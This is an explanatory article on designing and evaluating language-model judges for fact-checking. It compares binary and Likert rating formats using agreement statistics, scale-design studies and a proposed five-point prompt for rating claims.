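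Nechita's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Conformal Prediction for Complex Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* (2026), applied conformal prediction to PolitiFact's six ratings. It tested two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on more than 10,000 claims that PolitiFact checked between 2007 and January 2026. When the models judged a claim without evidence, the prediction sets for 90 percent coverage typically contained both true and false labels. When the models could read PolitiFact's article about the claim, the sets became small enough to help a human fact-checker.

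Like the earlier test with summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the second test mainly shows that models can follow a fact-checker's reasoning. The first result matters more to anyone inclined to trust a single rating from a model of this size, because "Mostly False" would have looked precise even though the model's set also included the opposite verdict.

For rating scales, some researchers return an unbroken range, such as 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, instead of a free set, which can skip points. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies nine range methods to models' ratings from 1 to 5, and *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) computes a range for each of several judges. Both treat a range as the natural choice because the points are in order. A range can hide a useful distinction when the evidence on a claim conflicts. A model may then give high probabilities to 1 and 5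 and low ones to 2, 3 and 4, but the range would have to include all five. A free set would contain only 1 and 5, so the reviewer could see that the model rates the two opposite answers as likely and partial truth as unlikely.

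## Which format gives more repeatable judgements?

A recalibrated rating helps a newsroom only if the model would give the claim a similar rating on another run. Two runs agree exactly more often with true-or-false labels than with a five-point scale, but so would random guesses. Researchers use several statistics to correct for chance agreement, and the choice of statistic can decide which format looks better.

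### Four measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of claims that receive the same verdict both times. Cohen's kappa compares it with the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is how often the runs would match if each kept its own mix of verdicts but assigned them to claims at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

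Kappa treats every mismatch alike, so a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives each mismatch a size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed mismatch / average mismatch expected by chance)

With linear weights, the size of a disagreement is the distance between the two ratings in points. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that distance, so a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

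The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from lasting differences between claims and not from changes between runs:

ICC = V_claims / (V_claims + V_runs)

Statisticians use several versions. This simple one treats the two runs as interchangeable.

### One hundred claims, rated twice

Suppose a model rates 100 claims from 1 to 5, then rates them again. The table gives invented counts of the claims that received each pair of ratings.

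| First run | Second run: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 14 |

The ratings match for 52 claims and differ by one point for the other 48. Each run uses every rating 20 times, so chance would produce 20 percent agreement, and kappa is (0.52 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.40. The average squared difference between the runs is 0.48, compared with 4 expected by chance, so the quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 0.48 / 4 = 0.88. The ratings have a variance of 2.00, of which 0.24 (half the average squared difference) comes from changes between runs, so the ICC is (2.00 − 0.24) / 2.00, also 0.88.

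If the software counts ratings of 4 and 5 as "true" and the rest as "false", only the 12 claims whose ratings moved between 3 and 4 change their label.

| Statistic | Five-point ratings | Labels after dichotomising |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 52% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| ICC | 0.88 | 0.75 |

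Binary labels look far more repeatable than Likert ratings by exact agreement and slightly more repeatable by linear weighted kappa, but less repeatable by quadratic weighted kappa and the ICC. Exact agreement is the right test if the newsroom prints the rating beside the claim, because readers would notice a 4 turning into a 3. If the newsroom uses the ratings to rank claims or compare averages, a one-point change matters little, so the ICC is the better guide.

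The ICC also depends on which claims are in the set. If the newsroom removed the plainly true and plainly false claims, the lasting variance might fall from 1.76 to 0.50. If the variance between runs stayed the same, the ICC would drop to 0.50 / 0.74, or 0.68, even though the model was no more erratic. So two formats need to be tested on the same claims to be compared fairly.

### What a report of agreement should include

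Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, examined how 24 recent papers reported agreement between model judges and people. For ratings from 1 to 5, they recommend weighted kappa or another measure that accounts for the order of the points. For binary labels, they show that five common statistics, including the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, always give the same number, so reporting more than one of them adds no evidence.

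Raw agreement is misleading when one label is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are true, and a judge recognises 5 of them and calls everything else false. It agrees with the reference on 95 percent of the claims, with a kappa of 0.64. A judge that always answers "false" agrees on 90 percent, with a kappa of 0. Kappa stays the same if the numbers of missed true claims and wrongly accepted false ones are swapped, so Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the full table of counts, which shows whether a judge is strict or lenient.

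If judges can answer "cannot tell", researchers must also choose how to count those answers when they calculate agreement. In one example, a judge and a human each labelled 100 items as met, not met or impossible to assess. They agreed on 71 percent of items (kappa 0.42) when items that either could not assess were left out, 70 percent (0.39) when those verdicts were counted as "not met", and 60 percent (0.37) when all three labels were kept separate. Anyone comparing a binary format with one that allows abstention needs to know which rule the researchers used.

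How ties are handled matters just as much when models choose the better of two answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 model judges with people on this task. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of such comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 84.9 percent but a kappa of only 0.51. The paper attributes such gaps to chance agreement, but its assumed chance rate of one third would give a kappa of 0.77. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, which probably explains much of the gap.

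### The practitioners' case for binary labels

People who build AI products often prefer binary labels. In the AI Evals FAQ's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), machine-learning engineer Hamel Husain recommends them for judging the output of AI systems. He argues that with five-point scales, annotators disagree about the difference between neighbouring points such as 3 and 4, they choose middle ratings to avoid hard decisions, and teams need more data to detect a difference.

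The complaint about neighbouring points is fair, and all 48 mismatches in the invented table are between neighbours. But binary labels also have a boundary, and claims near it switch between true and false. Fewer claims switch in the binary format, but each switch reverses the verdict. Models also don't always choose the middle of the scale. They avoided the ends when scoring clock drawings, but almost never answered "uncertain" when judging AI agents.

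The complaint about data usually points the wrong way. Suppose a newsroom wants to know whether one party's claims are truer than another's. The underlying truth scores in each group follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the group averages differ by 0.1. Cutting the scores at the median turns each one into "true" or "false". The height of the normal curve at its centre is 1/√(2π), or 0.399, so the share of "true" labels differs between the groups by about 0.1 × 0.399 = 0.04. A label that is "true" half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the difference is now 0.08 standard deviations instead of 0.1. The number of claims needed grows with the inverse square of that figure, so the binary labels have a relative efficiency of

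(0.399 / 0.5)² = 2/π ≈ 0.64.

The newsroom would need about 1,570 claims from each party to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with the full scores, or about 2,470 with the binary labels. With a five-point rating, it would need about 1,770 if the five ratings are equally common, because the rating is about 89 percent as efficient as the full scores. Binary labels lose more information when the cut is far from the median. If 90 percent of the claims fall on one side, the labels are only 34 percent as efficient as the full scores.

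Random changes in the ratings between runs can cancel this advantage. They reduce the ratings' efficiency roughly in proportion to their ICC, so five-point ratings keep about 0.89 × ICC. At an ICC of 0.72, that equals 0.64, the efficiency of binary labels that never change between runs. Below 0.72, such labels need fewer claims than the ratings do. If the binary labels also change, the ratings keep their advantage down to a lower ICC. The invented ratings, with an ICC of 0.88, keep about 78 percent of the efficiency, more than even perfectly repeatable binary labels could.

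The calculation assumes that most claims lie near the middle. If nearly all of them are plainly true or plainly false, true-or-false labels lose very little, and the simpler format is the better choice. Husain also favours binary labels because people assign them faster, but that hardly matters when a model does the labelling.

The AI Evals FAQ suggests tracking gradual progress with separate binary checks, such as whether an answer includes each of five expected facts. The total, from 0 to 5, is closer to Likert's method than a single rating is.

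### Binary labels made after the fact

A fair comparison would have a model judge the same claims several times in each format. Two recent studies report agreement or accuracy for both binary and graded verdicts, but both created the binary labels by merging graded ones.

*SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find flaws in proposals for software changes. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judged three times whether an agent's answer met each point that human experts had raised, which gave nine judgements for each of 39,698 items. The prompt offered five verdicts, among them "satisfied", "partial or incomplete" and "contradicted". The researchers then reduced these to three labels (satisfied, contradicted or neither) and to two (satisfied or not).

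| Measure | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two judgements | 94.1% | 92.3% |
| Fleiss' kappa (for more than two judgements) | 0.836 | 0.819 |
| All nine judgements identical | 85.8% | 81.5% |

Merging two labels can remove disagreements but never create them, so the two-label version was bound to have higher raw agreement. Merging labels doesn't always raise kappa, and the difference in kappa was only 0.017. The nine judgements came from three models, so the figures combine changes between runs with differences between models.

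*AgentJudgeBench*, in which models judged AI agents' use of software tools, shows that kappa can rise or fall. The prompt asked for a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Two of the judges, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 1 in 76.3 percent of cases, on 0.5 in 10.3 percent and on 0 in 1.3 percent. Readers can use the published percentages for every pair of verdicts to calculate agreement with the 0.5 scores treated in different ways.

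| Treatment of 0.5 | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as a separate verdict | 87.9% | 0.61 |
| Kept, with quadratic weights | Not applicable | 0.68 |
| Counted as a failure | 90.0% | 0.67 |
| Counted as a success | 97.2% | 0.47 |

Counting half points as successes gives the highest raw agreement but the lowest kappa, because almost every verdict is then a success and chance agreement is about 95 percent. Counting them as failures gives nearly the same kappa as the weighted three-point scale. The researchers' conversion, which changed the order of the judges, used neither rule and counted every 0.5 as correct.

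Graded verdicts can also be highly repeatable. In *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 14 models answered 222 questions about clinical guidelines and quoted the guidelines in support. One of the 14, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, also judged whether the quotations supported each claim fully, partially or not at all, or contradicted it. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing the model's verdicts. Kappa was 0.853 between the two researchers, and 0.858 and 0.810 between the model and each of them.

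The study asked only for graded verdicts, so it doesn't show whether binary labels would have been more repeatable. With 70 cases, a kappa of 0.85 could easily be off by about 0.1 in either direction. Agreement between models was lower, at 0.788 for DeepSeek-V4 Flash and GPT-5 mini and 0.647 for DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Grok 4.3.

The task is close to fact-checking with evidence supplied. Among the claims for which Claude Opus 5 supplied an accurate quotation, the quotations fully supported 37.8 percent and at least partially supported 99.7 percent. A binary label would have hidden this difference, making the model look poor or almost perfect depending on whether partial support counted as support.

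### Rewording the prompt

A model can answer one prompt the same way every time and still answer differently when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, tested this with 1,200 PolitiFact claims, 200 for each of the six labels. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B judged every claim with 20 prompts, half of them formal and half conversational. The models always picked their most likely answer, so any change in a model's judgement of a claim should come from the wording.

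Liu measured the agreement between two prompts in two ways. One counted only identical labels. The other gave partial credit:

agreement = 1 − (distance between the labels / largest possible distance)

With partial credit, labels two steps apart on a six-label scale score 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. Under this scoring, agreement varied by only about 3 percentage points across pairs of prompts. Liu concluded that the models' knowledge of the facts makes their verdicts less sensitive to changes in wording, and called the result "stubborn consistency" because the models were also often wrong.

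The results for identical labels do not fit that conclusion well. Agreement ranged from 0.46 to 0.71, so rewording the prompt changed the labels of 29 to 54 percent of the claims. The small variation that Liu emphasises shows only that most pairs of prompts agreed about equally often.

The partial-credit measure is also lenient. If the labels are evenly spaced, two random guessers would score 0.61. When Liu used it to compare the verdicts with PolitiFact's, GPT-4o mini scored 0.76 and Llama 0.71, while a program that always answered "half true" would score 0.70.

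The study didn't test a two-label format, so it can't rank the formats. For judgements that change with the prompt's wording, it suggests taking a majority vote over several prompts. In a separate task, sorting questions by the type of answer they ask for, GPT-4o mini's average agreement rose from 0.71 with single prompts to 0.95 with votes over ten prompts, at ten times the cost.

### Claims with several defensible labels

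Even careful judges sometimes disagree, because more than one verdict can be reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish what a rater believes from the option the rater has to pick. A forced choice allows only one option, while a response set lets the rater select every option that seems reasonable.

Suppose two raters both think that "true" and "false" are defensible for the claim that carrots improve eyesight. If each must choose one and does so at random, they will agree only half the time, so the binary labels will understate how much their views match. If each labels such cases "false" nine times in ten, they will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and the labels will look like fairly firm verdicts despite the raters' doubt.

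Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. The two raters would then agree every time. "Maybe" has a precise meaning here, unlike the midpoint of a five-point scale.

The problem affects which model a team selects as its judge. Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial models to rate how toxic online comments were. The usual method compares each model with a single correct label per item. It selected a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one selected by a method that allowed several defensible ratings. Toxicity is more a matter of opinion than most factual claims are, so the loss may be smaller for claims with a clear answer, but a similar loss is plausible for vague or partly true claims.

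### Repeatable and wrong

Poor repeatability limits accuracy. If two runs give opposite binary labels to 12 of 100 claims, one of the two labels for each of those claims is wrong, so the runs' average accuracy can't exceed 94 percent. But a model can make the same mistake on every run, so good repeatability doesn't guarantee accuracy.

Norman and colleagues found that language models can give highly repeatable judgements that are still biased. They had the models compare pairs of answers several times, and also swapped the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it favoured answers in one position about 69 percent of the time, compared with close to 50 percent for an unbiased judge. On JudgeBench, a harder set of comparisons with objectively correct answers, its kappa was only 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a milder version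 of the same bias.

A model judging a single claim can't favour an option because of its position, but it can have an equally repeatable bias towards "false". Asking it to judge each claim's negation as well would expose that bias, because a claim and its negation can't both be false.

Agreement between different models can mislead too. In *AgentJudgeBench*, the judges agreed with one another on 79.1 percent of verdicts when the prompt included the correct sequence of steps, and on 92.6 percent when it did not. Kappa also rose, from 0.42 to 0.56. The prompt without the steps told the judges to give 1 by default, and they mostly did. On hard tasks attempted by the two weakest agents, all six judges matched the reference less well without the correct steps.

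A majority vote removes errors that vary from run to run, but it keeps any bias that the judges share. In *SLR-Eval*, two people checked 852 of the items and agreed on 763. The majority of the nine model judgements differed from theirs on 32 of those 763, and in every case the models withheld credit that both people had given.

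## How many points should a scale have, and how should they be labelled?

Survey researchers have disagreed for decades about how many points a scale should have. In an experiment by Preston and Colman (2000), people rated shops and restaurants on scales with 2 to 11 points and on one with 101. Scales with two, three or four points were the least reliable and the worst at distinguishing good places from bad ones. Results improved up to about seven points, but people repeated their ratings less consistently on scales with more than ten. Among other studies reviewed by Jo and colleagues, some found that extra points make answers more consistent, and others that very fine scales make them less so.

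The numbers on a scale also affect ratings. When Schwarz and colleagues (1991) changed a scale's numbers from 0 to 10 into −5 to +5 and kept the same worded ends, people chose the lower half less often. A low number can mean that a quality such as success in life is lacking, while a negative number suggests the opposite, such as failure. Language models learned from human writing, so they may read numbers in a similar way.

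### Sixteen scales for the same texts

Jo and colleagues tested 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed fractions or only whole numbers, and either centred on zero (such as −2 to +2) or had no negative numbers (such as 1 to 5). Five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, scored 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. The researchers compared scales only when they differed in a single feature.

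They converted each score to a value from 0 to 1, using the same formula as for expected ratings, and counted values below 1/3 as low, values above 2/3 as high, and the rest as middle. Suppose a model rates a harmless comment 1 on the scale from 1 to 5. The converted score is (1 − 1) / 4 = 0, which counts as "not toxic". On the scale from −2 to +2, the model might take 0 to mean "no toxicity" and give the comment that rating. The converted score is then (0 + 2) / 4 = 0.5, which counts as "moderately toxic", even though the model may have judged the comment identically both times.

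| Feature changed | Average shift in converted score | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions or whole numbers | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Negative numbers or none | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Rounding causes part of the shift. A three-point scale with whole numbers allows only 0, 0.5 and 1 after conversion. Rounding to those values would move a perfectly steady judge's scores by 0.125 on average if they were spread evenly, and the models' scores moved by 0.146. On 21-point scales, rounding would explain a shift of only about 0.013, but the scores moved by 0.078. Adding negative numbers to a scale requires no rounding, so the shift that follows comes entirely from the models.

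Toxicity was the most sensitive task. Between 29 and 40 percent of the comments changed category, depending on the feature, compared with 13 to 15 percent of the news sentences and 8 to 10 percent of the reviews. Negative numbers had the largest effect. When fractions were allowed, 47 to 52 percent of comments fell in the top category on scales centred on zero, but only 12 to 22 percent did on scales without negative numbers. Jo and colleagues suggest this is because toxicity runs from none to a lot, whereas sentiment and political leaning run between two opposites.

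Detailed scoring instructions did not help. Half of the tests used a rubric that told the model to score aspects such as insults and threats before giving a final score. The average shifts and the shares of texts that changed category stayed within 0.007 of those without the rubric. Giving the three open models more room to reason reduced the shifts only slightly.

A claim can be anywhere from not at all correct to completely correct, so a truth scale from 1 to 5 is safer than one from −2 to +2. On the second scale, a model could use 0 to mean "false", "half true" or "unknown".

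### Agreement with people on three ranges

Consistent scores can still differ from human judgements. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came in equal numbers from six test sets, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. For the TruthfulQA items, the raters scored how truthful each answer was.

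The table gives the ICC between the students' and the models' average ratings of each item. The gap is the average difference between these ratings as a share of the scale's length.

| Scale | ICC, all items | Gap, all items | ICC, TruthfulQA | Gap, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.565 | 0.157 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.122 | 0.404 | 0.166 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.115 | 0.476 | 0.162 |

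The 0 to 5 scale did best overall and on four of the six test sets. The 0 to 100 scale was best for rating how similar two sentences are, and the 0 to 10 scale was best for rating chatbots' answers to general requests. The advantage is small, since on every scale the two averages differed by 11 to 12 percent of the range, or a little over half a point out of five. TruthfulQA, the set closest to fact-checking, had only 25 items. An ICC near 0.5 from so few items has a standard error of about 0.15, so chance could explain the differences between scales on that set.

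The experiment also doesn't show that five or six options are best. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so it compared ranges of numbers, not numbers of options. It had no binary scale.

Another problem is that the scale gave students who didn't know the answer no way to say so except a middling number. One TruthfulQA answer credited the line "You cannot find peace by avoiding life" to the novelist Michael Cunningham. The students gave it an average of 3.07 out of 5, while all six models gave it 0. Li and colleagues attribute such gaps to judgements that depend on a single fact, and some students may not have known who wrote the line.

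### Two, five, seven or eleven points

*Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie and colleagues, 2025) included a two-point scale. GPT-4o rated how relevant documents were to a search query, and software sorted the documents by rating. The table shows the average NDCG@10 over the paper's ten public test sets, next to the results for SciFact, whose queries are scientific claims, and Touché, which involves finding arguments. NDCG@10 measures the quality of the top ten results, giving more credit for relevant documents near the top, and equals 1 for a perfect order.

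| Points | Ten test sets | SciFact | Touché |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.527 | 0.706 | 0.427 |
| 3 | 0.558 | 0.730 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 0.568 | 0.744 | 0.400 |
| 7 | 0.574 | 0.758 | 0.387 |
| 11 | 0.571 | 0.753 | 0.359 |

About two thirds of the average gain came from adding a third point, and there was no improvement beyond seven. More points help a ranking because fewer documents tie. On Touché, however, more points made the rankings worse, and Godfrey and colleagues suspect that their general instructions about relevance did not suit a search for arguments. If so, a finer scale makes rankings worse when the question is badly specified, because it separates items more finely by the wrong quality.

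On the similar task of judging relevance, *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that models agreed less with people on graded ratings than on yes-or-no ones. The measure was plain kappa, which counts near misses as full disagreements. The models rarely gave irrelevant passages the top rating, but they often called them slightly or moderately relevant. However, when the researchers merged the graded ratings into two classes, the models overrated fewer passages than when they answered yes or no directly.

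Three smaller tests favour five points over seven:

- Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, had three models rate how badly a chatbot's stored memories of a user distorted its answers. They tried scales with 5 to 10 points on 30 samples. All three models gave the same rating for 40 percent of samples on the five-point scale, 33 percent on the seven-point scale and 13 percent on the ten-point scale.
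- *Judging the Judges* (2026) used expected ratings from two models on a set of health questions, and the resulting system scored 0.263 with five points and 0.254 with seven.
- *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) had one model rate creativity. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the reference on a five-point scale, −0.07 on a three-point scale and 0.01 on a seven-point scale.

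These differences are too small to settle the question. In *PersistBench*, the gap between 40 and 33 percent is two samples (12 against 10), and exact agreement tends to fall as options are added. The spread between the ratings as a share of the scale's length is a fairer measure, and it was 0.073 for five points and 0.080 for seven. The creativity correlations are all close to zero, so the ratings were poor on every scale.

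When Pulipaka and colleagues rated whether a chatbot had used helpful memories, they kept only three points, for failure, partial success and success, because people had found finer distinctions hard to confirm. A scale should have as many points as someone can define and check. Five is a reasonable number for rating the truth of a claim, and a sixth or seventh point would need a distinction that fact-checkers can apply. The best number also depends on what the scale measures, since a scale from 0 to 20 worked best when models rated their confidence in their own answers.

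### What "probably" and "unlikely" mean to a model

Many scales label their points with words like "probably true" or "unlikely". People assign these words fairly consistent but unevenly spaced values. A table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), compiled from earlier studies, puts "very unlikely" at 12 percent, "unlikely" at 20, "somewhat unlikely" at 31, "somewhat likely" at 59 and "very likely" at 85. The gap between "very unlikely" and "unlikely" is 8 percentage points, while the gap between "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat likely" is 28, so software that treats such labels as evenly spaced will distort the averages.

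In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn eleven words for likelihood into numbers from 0 to 100. On average, the models put the words in the same order as people do, and they agreed closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other words higher values than people do. "Possible" was the least stable, averaging about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People's answers for it were split between values near 0 and values near 50.

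Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used the words consistently. A model received a number, chose a word for it, and then, in a separate request, turned that word back into a number. GPT-5.5's answers were 4.5 points from the original number on average. Four models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Mistral 7B, were off by more than 26 points on average, which is worse than the 25-point average error they would have had by always answering 50.

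In early trials, some models reversed the scale and gave higher numbers to less likely events, so Petridis and colleagues added a sentence stating that a higher number always means more likely. Even so, when they asked GPT-5.4 nano to explain its answers, it once gave "impossible" a 90 percent chance.

A model's own knowledge can also change how it interprets words that express uncertainty. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences in which a named person believes something is, for example, "likely" or "doubtful", and asked how probable that person thinks it is. When the statement couldn't be checked, 7 of 10 models matched typical human answers better than individual people did. When the statement was a well-known fact or falsehood, the six best models rated the same words 7 points lower on average for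 false statements than for true ones, and 49.5 points lower for "possible". People showed a much smaller difference.

These experiments tested how models interpret words, not how they choose between labels for a claim. The results still support keeping probability words out of a truth scale, because the words have unstable values and describe confidence, not degree of truth.

### Does the order of the options matter?

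The order of the answer options affects ratings in some tasks. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) had models answer survey questions as members of particular social groups, and reversed the answer options in half of the prompts. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the average answers for the two orders differed by about 0.20, which is twice the average effect of the scale features that Jo and colleagues changed. The models tended to favour options that came later in the list.

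*Stance Drift* (2026) found a much smaller effect of option order. Its prompts offered five options from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and reversing them moved the study's main measure from 0.570 to 0.584. Individual ratings may still have changed more than this, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a summary measure.

Order can also matter when one prompt asks for several ratings. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had six judges rate stories and summaries on four or six criteria, and varied each criterion's place in the list. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the criterion's place had a statistically significant effect on its rating.

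Other features of a prompt can matter more than order. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports that telling a model about earlier feedback from readers or another judge raised its scores in every configuration. Changing the score format raised or lowered the ratings but left the ranking of the texts much the same. A cut point that works on one scale may therefore fail on another, even if the claims rank nearly the same on both.

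### A five-point prompt for claims

The following prompt applies these findings to a claim that comes with evidence.

> Rate how much of the claim is correct, using only the evidence below.
>
> - 1 = Incorrect. No significant part of the claim is right.
> - 2 = Mostly incorrect. A small part is right, or the claim holds only in special cases that it does not mention.
> - 3 = Partly correct. One main part is right and another is wrong, or the claim holds in some common cases and fails in others.
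> - 4 = Mostly correct. The main point is right, but a detail is wrong or missing.
> - 5 = Correct. Every significant part is right, and nothing important is missing.
> - X = Cannot tell. The evidence is too weak or too contradictory to choose a number, or the claim has several readings that deserve different numbers.
>
> If you are unsure, choose X rather than 3. Answer with one character.

Given suitable evidence, "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" should get a 1, and the claim that carrots improve eyesight should get a 2. "Canberra is the capital and largest city of Australia" should get a 3. Harry Reid's claim about Mitt Romney's taxes should get an X because nobody could check it.

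The scale has five points because two or three lose information and the case for seven is weak. It starts at 1 because negative numbers changed the meaning of the low end for both people and models. The sentence about the scale's direction is there to prevent the reversal that Petridis and colleagues saw. Each definition describes the content of the claim, so a model does not have to decide what probability a word like "probably" stands for.

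A fact-checker can say whether a particular 3 was wrong only if the scale defines what a 3 means, but definitions alone will not make the ratings accurate. Rubrics did not steady the scores in Jo and colleagues' test, and *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made five model judges agree more with one another but not with people.

"Cannot tell" has its own symbol because a midpoint that covers several problems collects many answers. Jo and colleagues' prompt told models to use the middle of the scale for news sentences whose leaning was neutral, mixed or unclear. Depending on the scale, models put 44 to 67 percent of sentences there, compared with 19 percent in the reference labels. Part of the gap arises because those labels described the news outlet, not the sentence. The symbol is a letter because software could average a 0 as if it were the bottom of the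 scale.

If token probabilities are available, a one-character answer lets software calculate an expected rating from the probabilities of the five numbers and treat the probability of X separately.

The prompt asks only one question, so the order of criteria cannot affect the answer. Questions about evidence strength or confidence should go in separate requests. The prompt should also leave out earlier verdicts and other readers' reactions. To check whether the order of the scale points affects ratings, a newsroom can resend a sample of claims with the list running from 5 down to 1, keeping each number's meaning the same. If the ratings differ, it can rate every claim in both orders and average the two ratings.

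No one has tested this exact wording, so it needs testing on claims that experts have already rated. Jo and colleagues also advise repeating any important analysis on at least one other scale. For example, if a newsroom finds that one party's claims are truer than another's on a scale from 1 to 5, the finding should also hold on a scale from 1 to 7.
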